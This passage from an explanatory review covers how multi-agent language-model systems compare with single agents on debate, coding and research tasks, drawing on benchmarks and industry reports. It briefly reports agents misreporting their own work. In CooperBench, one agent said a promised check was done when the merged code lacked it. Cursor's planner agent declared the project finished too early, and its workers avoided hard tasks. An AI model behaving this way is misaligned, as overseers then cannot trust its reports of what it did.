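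The theorem's most important assumption is that every answer adds one ball, however good or bad the reasoning behind it. In the gem example, agent 1 read a worked solution and adopted a correct step from it, rather than just counting answers. If agents find correct reasoning even a little more persuasive than incorrect reasoning, each correct answer adds more balls on average than an incorrect one, and the expected belief in the correct answer rises. The theorem therefore leaves room for debate to help, but only if the agents can tell good arguments from bad ones.

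Hu and colleagues (2025) instead treat debate as inference about an underlying concept, and prove that under certain conditions it can beat the agents' initial majority vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares this view with the urn model. The theorems from the two models are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what agents learn from a reply.

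### Voting and talking measured separately

To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, Choi and colleagues had five agents vote before any discussion, and compared this with votes after two, three or five rounds of debate. The table gives averages over seven sets of questions for debates in which every agent read every other agent's reply:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
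| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting alone had the best average with both models, but much of its lead came from arithmetic and GSM8K, where wrong answers vary widely. On the other five sets, all multiple choice, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% with Qwen, compared with 69.1% for voting. With Llama, voting led by 66.1% to 64.7%. These differences are small, so the results support the claim that debate adds little to voting better than the claim that debate is worse.

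Stronger models gave similar results. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, no debate beat the vote by more than a point on any of four tests. Huang and colleagues also found little difference between debate and voting across ten benchmarks. With Llama-3.3-70B, Du and colleagues' form of debate averaged 62.4% and self-consistency averaged 61.6%. With Qwen-2.5-72B, debate averaged 63.6% and self-consistency averaged 63.8%.

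The urn model predicts that the agents' average accuracy stays flat during a debate. Choi and colleagues call their measurements "essentially flat", which is fair for most of the question sets. On formal logic, though, the Qwen agents fell from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5. Accuracy may also have dropped before the first measurement. Single Qwen agents averaged 81.4% in arithmetic, but the debating agents averaged only 54.0% in round 1. If round 1 comes after the first exchange, as the paper's notation suggests, that exchange lowered accuracy considerably. Correct agents sometimes adopt wrong agents' answers, which the urn model assumes is no more likely than the reverse.

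A near-zero average difference between debate and voting can also hide large differences on individual questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found debate only slightly ahead of voting overall, with many wins and losses cancelling out. A system that could predict when to debate could keep the wins. In the study, predictions based on three initial votes could identify questions on which debate was safe, but not those on which it was useful.

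### Errors in reading the answers

Some of debate's early advantage may have come from how the software picked the final answer out of each reply. Choi and colleagues told every agent to put its answer in a fixed format, and then repeated the GSM8K test with the extraction method that Du and colleagues had used:

| Method, with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | Fixed answer format | Earlier extraction method |
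|---|---|---|
| One agent | 87.1% | 66.2% |
| Vote without discussion | 94.0% | 67.0% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 88.7% | 75.3% |

Debate beats voting by eight points with the earlier scoring method but loses by five with the fixed format. The earlier method marked many correct replies as wrong because it failed to find the answer in them. The effect of changing the method is as large as most of the gains that debate studies report, but it doesn't show that Du and colleagues' original lead was an artefact, since they used a different model.

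Huang and colleagues found that other methods' scores also depended on how answers were judged. AgentVerse, a system that recruits a team of agents for each task, scored 79.0% on MATH when a language model judged the answers and 25.6% under one set of fixed rules. Another method fell from first place to tenth when the scoring changed. Language-model judges agreed with people more than 98% of the time, while the best rule-based scorer agreed with them only 65% of the time.

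Format errors also occur inside multi-agent systems, when one agent's reply doesn't have the form the next step requires. AgentVerse, for instance, needs a list with a set number of team members, written in a particular layout. If the model writes the list differently, the run can end without an answer. Huang and colleagues examined AgentVerse's failures with Qwen-2.5-14B and attributed 57% of the failures on MATH to format errors, along with 53% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about 22% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

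They picked this case because AgentVerse had done unusually badly with small models, so the shares are probably higher than normal, though they saw similar errors in two other methods. A single agent that writes one answer has far fewer chances to make these errors. Part of what looks like poor teamwork is therefore a failure to follow the required output format, which should become rarer as models get better at following instructions.

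### When an exchange adds something

Agents built on different models are less likely to make the same mistakes. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT and Bard debate 20 GSM8K problems. Alone, Bard solved 11 and ChatGPT solved 14, and together they solved 17 by debating. This is promising, but 20 problems is a small sample. *HCP-MAD* (2026), a debate system that mixes models, scored 54.04% on GPQA, compared with 52.53% when independent agents voted. That is a difference of three questions if the test was the usual subset of 198.

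Mixing models improves voting too, so a mixed debate should be judged by whether it beats a vote among the same models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) makes this comparison for small models. Giving copies of one model different roles adds less variety. When Choi and colleagues told Qwen agents to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, debate scored up to 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting, but voting still scored higher on GSM8K.

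Discussion helps more when answers are easier to check than to find. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who sees 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. If each of five agents independently has a 30% chance of finding the factors, a majority will find them only 16% of the time, but at least one agent will 83% of the time. In a discussion, one is enough if the others can recognize a correct answer.

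Choi and colleagues estimated how much a perfect check would help debate by locking in each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, the Qwen agents averaged 82.9%, six points above simple voting. A real system couldn't do this without already knowing the answers. When they used the majority's answer in place of the correct one, debate improved to about 76%, still no better than voting.

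*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also found that groups often fail to choose a correct answer that one of their members has given. In its debates among ten copies of a small model, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly exceeded the vote's accuracy by up to 32.3 percentage points. Unguided discussion did not close this gap, and agents that corrected their own work in isolation were more accurate for the compute they used. When a program can check answers, for example by multiplying two factors to verify a factorization, it can test every agent's answer without any discussion.

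Outside evidence affects the chance of a correct answer more directly, because an agent can learn something that was not in the question. Wu and colleagues had a person give each of their systems hints on a geometry problem that none of them had solved. One hint was that every point on the plane they were looking for is equally far from two given planes. With these hints, AutoGen solved the problem in all three attempts. Tools have a similar effect. On GAIA, a test of assistant tasks such as finding information on the web, Huang and colleagues' tool-using system scored 171% higher than a single call to the same model, GPT-4.1, without tools.

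In nearly all of these debates, every agent had the same question and the same facts. When agents start with different facts, a vote can fail even if each agent reasons perfectly. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave one agent a customer's requirements and another the specifications of a product, and asked whether the two matched. Combining the agents' separate probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing the specifications to a final agent did so in all 60.

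## What conversing agents achieve on programming

Teams of people already divide software work among planners, coders and testers, and anyone can run the result to see whether it works. ChatDev and MetaGPT, two simulated software companies from 2023, differ on whether their agents should chat.

### ChatDev's chain of chats

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides a project into five subtasks: designing the program, writing the code, filling in missing parts, reviewing the code by reading it, and testing it by running it. Two agents handle each subtask in a separate chat. One gives instructions and the other carries them out, with prompts modelled on CAMEL's. In code review, for instance, a reviewer instructs a programmer. The chat ends after ten rounds, or sooner if two revisions in a row leave the code unchanged.

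Later agents receive the design or code from earlier phases, but not the discussion behind it. This keeps their inputs short, but a detail raised in discussion is lost unless the agents write it into the design.

ChatDev's other main idea is to let the assistant reverse roles when instructions are vague and ask the instructor for details before answering. Qian and colleagues call this communicative dehallucination. For example, if a reviewer complains that the program fails to load a library, the programmer asks for the library's exact name and the class it needs before editing the code. The method handles one problem at a time, so a review can need many rounds, and it only helps with gaps that the assistant notices.

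### MetaGPT's shared documents

Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, compared free conversation to the telephone game, in which a message changes as people whisper it along a line. Their agents write documents with a fixed format instead:

1. A product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document.
2. An architect lists the files, data structures and interfaces, and draws a diagram of how the parts call one another.
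3. A project manager divides the design into tasks.
4. An engineer writes the code and its own unit tests, runs them, and fixes any errors, with up to three retries.
5. A quality engineer writes further tests.

Each document goes into a shared message pool. Every role subscribes to the kinds of document it needs, so the architect can read the requirements and ignore the test reports. An agent starts work once all the documents it depends on have arrived.

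The pool lets an engineer check the original requirements instead of relying on the architect's version. An agent can still leave something out of a document, so Hong and colleagues' claim that the documents contain all the necessary information is too strong.

Agents can also misread each other when the format is fixed. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) describes a MetaGPT run in which the coder wrote times as hours and minutes in a scheduling field that accepts only a whole number from 0 to 23. The tester should have checked the field's format before testing the schedule.

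### Two tests with opposite winners

Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev on short program descriptions from a collection of 1,200 that they had built. They compared it with MetaGPT and with GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes the whole program in one step. All three used GPT-3.5.

| | GPT-Engineer | MetaGPT | ChatDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with no placeholder code | 50.2% | 48.3% | 56.0% |
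| Programs that ran | 35.8% | 41.5% | 88.0% |
| Similarity of code to description | 0.789 | 0.760 | 0.802 |
| Quality (the three multiplied) | 0.142 | 0.152 | 0.395 |
| Tokens per program | 7,183 | 29,279 | 22,949 |

None of these measures tests whether a program does what its description specifies, so a bank program that mixes up days and months could score as well as a correct one. However, human judges preferred ChatDev's programs to GPT-Engineer's in 90% of comparisons and to MetaGPT's in 88%.

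It is also unclear how much of ChatDev's lead came from dialogue. When Qian and colleagues stopped the process after the first draft of the code, 77% of the programs already ran, more than twice GPT-Engineer's share. Filling in missing code then raised the quality score from 0.251 to 0.369. Review barely changed the score, and testing brought it to 0.395. When all these stages ran but the agents' requests for details were removed, the score fell to 0.309.

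Removing the agents' role descriptions reduced quality the most, to 0.221. But those descriptions included practical instructions that a developer could also give to a single agent, such as to prefer a graphical interface or to look carefully for bugs.

Hong and colleagues got the opposite ranking. On seven software projects of their own, MetaGPT scored 3.75 out of 4 for how well the code ran, and ChatDev scored 2.25. People had to correct MetaGPT's code an average of 0.83 times per project, and ChatDev's 2.5 times. Each team's system won on that team's own test, so the results don't settle whether chats or documents work better.

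On two public tests of short Python problems, MetaGPT with GPT-4 solved 85.9% of the 164 problems in HumanEval and 87.7% of the 427 in MBPP, the best results at the time. Running the code and fixing the errors accounted for 4.2 points of the HumanEval score and 5.4 points of the MBPP score. In a separate check on two projects, an engineer agent working alone scored 1 out of 4 for how well the code ran, and a team of four roles scored 4. The lone engineer had no requirements document or design to work from, so the gain may have come from planning first, which a single agent can also do.

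These scores are now mainly of historical interest. A HumanEval problem requires only one function and includes everything the programmer needs to know, so it hardly tests whether agents can share information. Later tests use real software projects. SWE-bench, for example, gives an agent a problem reported in an open-source project and runs the project's tests on its solution. Ishfaq and Melo point out that on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, a simple pipeline without agents was among the best open-source systems and cost less.

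*WideSWE* (2026) contains 120 tasks in which a single feature or fix requires changes in several code repositories. The best of the seven systems it evaluated completed 42.5% of them. The agents overlooked necessary changes, or recognized them but left them unfinished.

### A separate agent to check for unsafe code

Wu and colleagues used 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, to compare OptiGuide's separate Safeguard with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code.

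They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged tasks that really are unsafe. Recall $R$ is the share of unsafe tasks that the checker flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a checker flags 40 of the 100 tasks, and 36 of those are among the 50 unsafe ones. Its precision is 36/40 = 0.9, its recall is 36/50 = 0.72, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.8. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A checker that flags only five tasks, all correctly, has perfect precision but an F1 score of just 0.18. One that flags every task scores 0.67 because half the tasks are unsafe.

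Wu and colleagues found that the separate Safeguard raised the F1 score by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo, and concluded that the multi-agent design was necessary. The test is good evidence that checking code in a separate step helps, particularly with a weaker model. It is much weaker evidence that conversation helps, because the Safeguard needs little besides the code, which arrives in one message. A developer could get nearly the same check by calling the single agent a second time with only the code and the safety instructions.

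### Two agents on the same code

Building features that overlap is a harder test of communication, because each agent needs to know what the other is doing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 such tasks, created from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two compatible features that average 52 changed lines each and tend to affect the same code. In one task, the first agent changes the part of a library that saves data so that images can be edited, and the second adds backups to the same part.

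Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. It can message the other agent at any time, and the message appears in the recipient's input at its next step. When both have finished, software merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if both sets of tests pass.

Khatua and colleagues compared these pairs with a single agent that built both features, and with pairs that could not send messages:

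| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Across the five models, the success rate fell from 31.9% with one agent to 17.1% with two agents that could talk to each other. This is a relative drop of 46%, larger than the 30% reported in the paper's abstract.

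Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but the messages made almost no difference to the final result. They did help agents avoid conflicting edits. With GPT-5, an ordinary merge gave working code in 20.4% of tasks when the agents could talk and 13.9% when they couldn't. When the software instead kept both agents' lines wherever they clashed, both figures rose to about 27%.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing agreement on where to edit from agreement on what to build. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in the first turn had merge conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers. In one failed run, the agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

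To find out why pairs failed, the team read 50 unsuccessful runs. They attributed 26% to communication itself, as when one agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer. In another 32%, an agent broke a commitment. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it done, but the merged code didn't contain it. In the remaining 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. So in roughly three-quarters of the failures, an agent had stated a plan or made a promise, and the problem was what the agents did afterwards.

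Success on 46 tasks fell as groups grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent brings its own feature, because there is more to get right. But if each agent succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, groups of three would succeed 57% of the time and groups of four 47%. The actual results were well below that, which suggests that coordination became harder.

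These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. The setup was also unusually strict, because neither agent could look at the other's code to check a promise before relying on it.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Large teams of coding agents in 2026 mostly worked through a shared repository, where every agent could see the others' finished work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how he had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor.

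The team had no orchestrator, and the agents couldn't message one another. Each agent repeated the same cycle:

1. It claimed a task by adding a small text file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control program Git forced the second to choose another.
2. It did the work in its own copy of the code, merged in the other agents' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its claim.
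3. A new session then started with an empty history.

Each new session had to learn the state of the project from the files. Carlini therefore told the agents to keep detailed notes on their progress, and agents stuck on a bug often listed the fixes that had failed. These notes conveyed some of what agents might otherwise have sent in messages, and any agent could read them.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could pick a different one. Building the Linux kernel was much harder to divide because it is a single large job. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

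Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files in that selection, and the test could then narrow it down. Different agents could now look for different bugs. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and finding those required another search.

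Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic tests, but the problem never fully went away. The compiler also relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, called the compiler a "competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison (2026) quotes.

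### Planners and workers at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried a similar scheme and had to abandon it. According to *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026), its agents had equal status and used one shared file to see what the others were doing and claim tasks. Agents had to lock the file before changing it, but they held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it, and 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

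Carlini's agents also used locks, but each lock covered a single task, whereas Cursor's agents all waited for the same file. That probably explains much of the difference, although the models differed too.

Cursor then gave the agents separate roles. One version put a single agent in charge of planning, assigning tasks, reviewing code and merging it. This agent sometimes stopped for no apparent reason, did the workers' jobs itself or declared the project finished too early. In a follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the design that replaced it:

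- A root planner is responsible for the whole project. It creates tasks and writes no code.
- Subplanners take over parts of the project and can create further subplanners.
- Workers each complete one task in their own copy of the code. They don't talk to other workers and know nothing of the wider plan.

When a worker finishes, it writes a single hand-off to the planner that requested the task, covering what it did and any concerns, findings and departures from the plan. Workers learn about each other's work only through new tasks and the code.

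Using this approach, hundreds of agents spent about a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour. Requiring every commit to be free of errors nearly stopped work, because many agents would rush to fix the same small mistake. Lin decided to tolerate a low, steady error rate and recommended a separate clean-up before release. An agent that checked and merged the other agents' work also became a bottleneck, so the team removed it.

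Some of the worst problems came from the instructions. A vague request to implement web standards led the agents to work on obscure features, and the first version of the browser had a design that could not be extended into a complete browser. Fortune (2026) described the project as buggy, incomplete and expensive. Lin later conceded in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that the browser "fell far short of polished software".

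In July 2026, Cursor reported on a new system that it had set to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation alone. According to *Cursor Agent Swarms*, the company this time scored the results on an outside measure, an existing set of database tests called sqllogictest. The Decoder reported that the new system made 1,000 commits a second, more than Git could handle, and still kept planning and coding strictly separate.

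### Tests, separable work and conversation

The largest of these teams worked on a mathematical proof written as code, so that a computer can check every step. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that 1,000 agents reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using general tools and a shared database. Such a proof suits a large team because agents can use an intermediate result while another agent is still proving it, and the checker will reject a faulty proof however confident the agent that wrote it is.

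None of these accounts compares the same large project with and without messages, so they can't isolate what made the teams succeed. The best evidence that separable work matters comes from the Linux kernel. The agents could already fix the bugs, but 16 of them progressed no faster than one until Carlini found a way to split the job. *Claim Plane* (2026), a study of how to stop coding agents from making clashing changes, cites a system called Co-Coder that improved accuracy, cost and speed when the agents' parts depended little on one another.

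Parts of a divided task can still depend on each other. When agents in *WideSWE* handled each repository separately, they completed some changes they would otherwise have missed, but overall success did not rise. When they worked on the repositories together, they could use information from related code to make and check their changes.

Outside tests let an agent check whether the combined program works without trusting another agent's report. The agents building the compiler could merge everyone's changes and run the tests on the result, whereas the pairs in *CooperBench* could not see the merged code before the final check. Part of the pairs' poor performance may therefore come from their isolation. If so, agents that share a repository should do better.

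The evidence is weakest for conversation itself. The agents that built the compiler exchanged no messages, Cursor's worker agents sent only hand-offs, and the pairs of agents in *CooperBench* did no better when they could talk. But people did much of the coordinating in the large projects. For example, Carlini, not an agent, worked out how to divide the kernel.

Also, tests can replace communication only for requirements that someone has written into them. Existing test suites specified in detail what a C compiler should do. In the bank example, a tester that never learns the date format may write a test that expects 03/04 to mean 4 March, and the faulty program will pass it.

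## Several agents compared with one at the same cost

A team of agents nearly always makes more model calls than the single agent that researchers compare it with. More calls can raise a score without any teamwork, because one agent could use them to think longer, check its answer or try again. This makes the early results for CAMEL and debate hard to interpret. To find out what dividing the work adds, researchers have to give the single agent as much compute as the whole team uses.

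### What has to be equal

The single agent and the group also need the same model, tools and information. AutoGen's mathematics test, for example, compared a pair of agents that could run code with a model that couldn't.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a theorem by Ao and colleagues that scores cannot show how much coordination contributed if two designs also differ in their tools, retrieved documents or transcript length. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore tested five ways of coordinating Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools, prompt template and limit on output per call. The agents forecast the outcomes of 100 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. No difference between any two designs was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The test controlled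 for information but not for cost, because the total amount of computation still varied.

Cost is harder to equalise because there are several ways to count it. Agents in a group chat read far more than they write, so a budget that covers only output tokens leaves out most of the tokens a team uses.

### Equal limits on thinking

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with teams of agents under the same budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes before it answers. The questions required linking several facts, such as finding a person's employer and then the city where that employer was founded. The single agent got the whole budget in one call. In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, each worker got an equal share of the budget and passed its result on, and a last agent wrote the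 answer. Four other team designs, including debate, had the same total budget.

These are averages over four models and two sets of questions:

| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the models hardly reasoned, so the first row is of little use for comparing the designs. From 500 tokens on, the single agent had the best average, but debate and two other designs came within a point of it when the budget was generous. Only the teams that divided the question into parts stayed clearly behind. The abstract's wording, "match or outperform", is therefore more accurate than the paper's title.

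The token limits were maximums, and the teams used more of their allowance than the single agent did. Under the 1,000-token limit, the sequential team of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents wrote about twice as much visible reasoning as the single agent but answered fewer of the 1,175 harder questions correctly (337, compared with 389). The team got 72 right that the single agent missed, often because the team had considered more possible answers, but it missed 124 that the single agent got right. In 23 of those 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

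### Why passing text on cannot add information

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything the single agent has in front of it, and $M$ the messages that a team produces from $C$. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The data processing inequality states that

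$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M).$$

The lowest possible error rate follows the same order. An agent with $C$ could write the message $M$ itself, ignore everything else and answer from $M$. It can therefore always do at least as well as an agent that receives only $M$:

$$P_e(C) \leq P_e(M).$$

In the bank example, suppose the coder considers the two date orders equally likely. The client's remark settles which one is right, so it carries one bit of information. If the planner leaves the remark out, even a perfect coder will choose the right order only half the time, and agents that never saw the remark cannot recover the missing bit through discussion.

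The inequality is not in dispute, but it applies to a reader with unlimited computing power. If an agent already has the number 8,051, the message "83 × 97" adds no information in this sense, because the number determines its factors, but it saves the agent the work of finding them. The argument also assumes that the team starts with the same information as the single agent. If several agents read different documents that together would not fit in one context window, their messages can include facts that the single agent never saw.

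Real models also fail to use everything in a long input. Tran and Kiela represent this as a damaged version of $C$, and the theorem doesn't determine whether that version is better or worse than $M$. They tested this by damaging the input of a small model, Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of its tokens with random ones, the single agent led. At 70%, the sequential team was clearly better, and replacing tokens with a mask symbol gave a similar result. But when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. An ordinary long transcript is much closer to this last condition than to text in which most of the words are random.

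A summary can still help if a model reasons better from a short text than from the raw material. *What Does Information Theory Say About Designing Agentic Systems?* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) describes research tools as systems in which smaller models compress what they find and a larger model works from their summaries.

### Google's 260 configurations

Tran and Kiela's agents had no tools. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents that did, on tasks that took several steps. The team, mostly at Google, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same prompts and tools for every design. Each combination of model, design and benchmark is a configuration, and there were 260 in all. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

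- Independent: the agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns the work, checks it and combines the results.
- Decentralised: every agent exchanges messages with every other.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator is in charge, but the agents also exchange some messages directly.

The changes in the last two columns are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

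| Benchmark and type of task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent, financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, finding facts on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench, office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line jobs | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
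| PlanCraft, crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Decentralised teams did best on web searches (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged over every benchmark and kind of team, the change was −0.3%.

Judging by the logs, the finance and Minecraft results probably differed so much because the finance work was easier to divide usefully among agents. To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into the grid and crafted the item, all in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work. In finance, one agent could study news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third examined operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. A single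 agent had to research these subjects one after another and ran out of turns before it had covered them all.

Centralised teams took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for one agent, and had less than a third as many successes per token. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of all the systems as matched for reasoning tokens. They suggest that the matching didn't count some of the tokens the teams read and wrote. If the teams did use more tokens, their losses are more striking, and the extra tokens may explain part of their gain in finance.

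The number of turns also rose faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents on web development tasks, but the total number of tokens, which the user pays for, kept rising as agents joined.

### Seventeen times the errors?

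The study is best known for its error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. These factors cannot mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes as single agents, because the single agents already failed more than half the time.

The factors are estimates, based on the tokens in the run logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues also define a plainer measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. With average success rates of 37.0% for independent teams and 46.6% for one agent, this is

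$$\frac{1-0.370}{1-0.466} = \frac{0.630}{0.534} \approx 1.18.$$

The paper puts this measure at about 1.1 to 1.3. Teams in which somebody checks the work do better on both measures, but the larger figures didn't help to predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other measurements, such as efficiency. The larger figures also come from ordinary runs, so they don't show what happens to a false message that a researcher plants.

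### A rule for choosing a design

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict how well a configuration would do. Its most quoted result is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average, the estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P.$$

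This reaches zero at $P \approx 0.17$, a score of about 45%. Such a threshold is plausible, because a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement while the coordination overhead remains. On configurations not used to fit it, the model predicted the best design 87% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model that used only the agents' general ability.

However, those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, so the 87% doesn't show how well the rule would work on a new kind of task. The statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in scores, and a much simpler version using only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, and Kim and colleagues call the term behind the threshold a directional pattern, not a confirmed effect.

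The table contains exceptions too. Office tasks were well above the threshold, but decentralised teams did better on them than a single agent. Command-line jobs were below it, but centralised teams did much worse. The contrast between finance and Minecraft is a better guide for developers, who should ask before adding agents whether the parts of the job can proceed without waiting for one another.

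The study used models from 2025 and ran only 20 tasks per configuration on the software and command-line benchmarks. If the 45% rule holds, newer models should need teams less often on these benchmarks, because a single agent now does better.

### Cognition and Anthropic in June 2025

Two companies that build agents had already reached opposite conclusions from experience. In June 2025, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". The same month, Anthropic described a team of agents it had built for research.

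Yan's first principle, as *Cognition / Devin* summarises it, is that agents should share their full traces and not just individual messages. A subagent that receives only a description of its own subtask has no information about what the others have decided, or why. His second principle, which My Weird Prompts' *Making Multi-Agent AI Actually Work* quotes, is that actions carry implicit decisions. Yan's example, which he also discussed in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), was a clone of the game Flappy Bird. If one agent makes the background and another makes the bird, each has to choose a visual style, and neither mentions its choice. The two parts may not match, even if each is well made.

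Sharing full traces solves only part of this problem. When two agents work at the same time, each has to choose a style before the other's choice appears in the shared traces. If they instead take turns and read everything, they cost more than one agent and work no faster. Yan therefore preferred to give a coding task to a single agent with carefully managed context. Pairs of agents in *CooperBench* later built incompatible code even though they knew each other's plans, which gave his worry some support.

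Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research, starts several subagents that search at the same time in their own context windows, and then combines their findings. On Anthropic's internal research tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%, according to ZenML, which publishes case studies of AI systems. One task was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the post had cured him of his scepticism about such systems.

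Anthropic reported that its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. Token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. The team's 90.2% lead therefore can't be credited to the division of labour, although it doesn't follow that 80% of the lead came from using more tokens. A fairer test would have let the single agent continue with a fresh context window until it had used as many tokens as the team. On a task such as listing board members, that might have closed much of the gap, though the user would have waited longer.

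### Reading and writing

The two posts conflict less than their titles suggest. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, compared them and concluded that reading is easier to divide among agents than writing. Two agents can read different web pages without interfering with each other, but if they edit the same program, they can make incompatible choices that somebody then has to reconcile. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly notes that subagents in Anthropic's research tool don't change a shared environment, whereas copies of Claude Code can change the same files.

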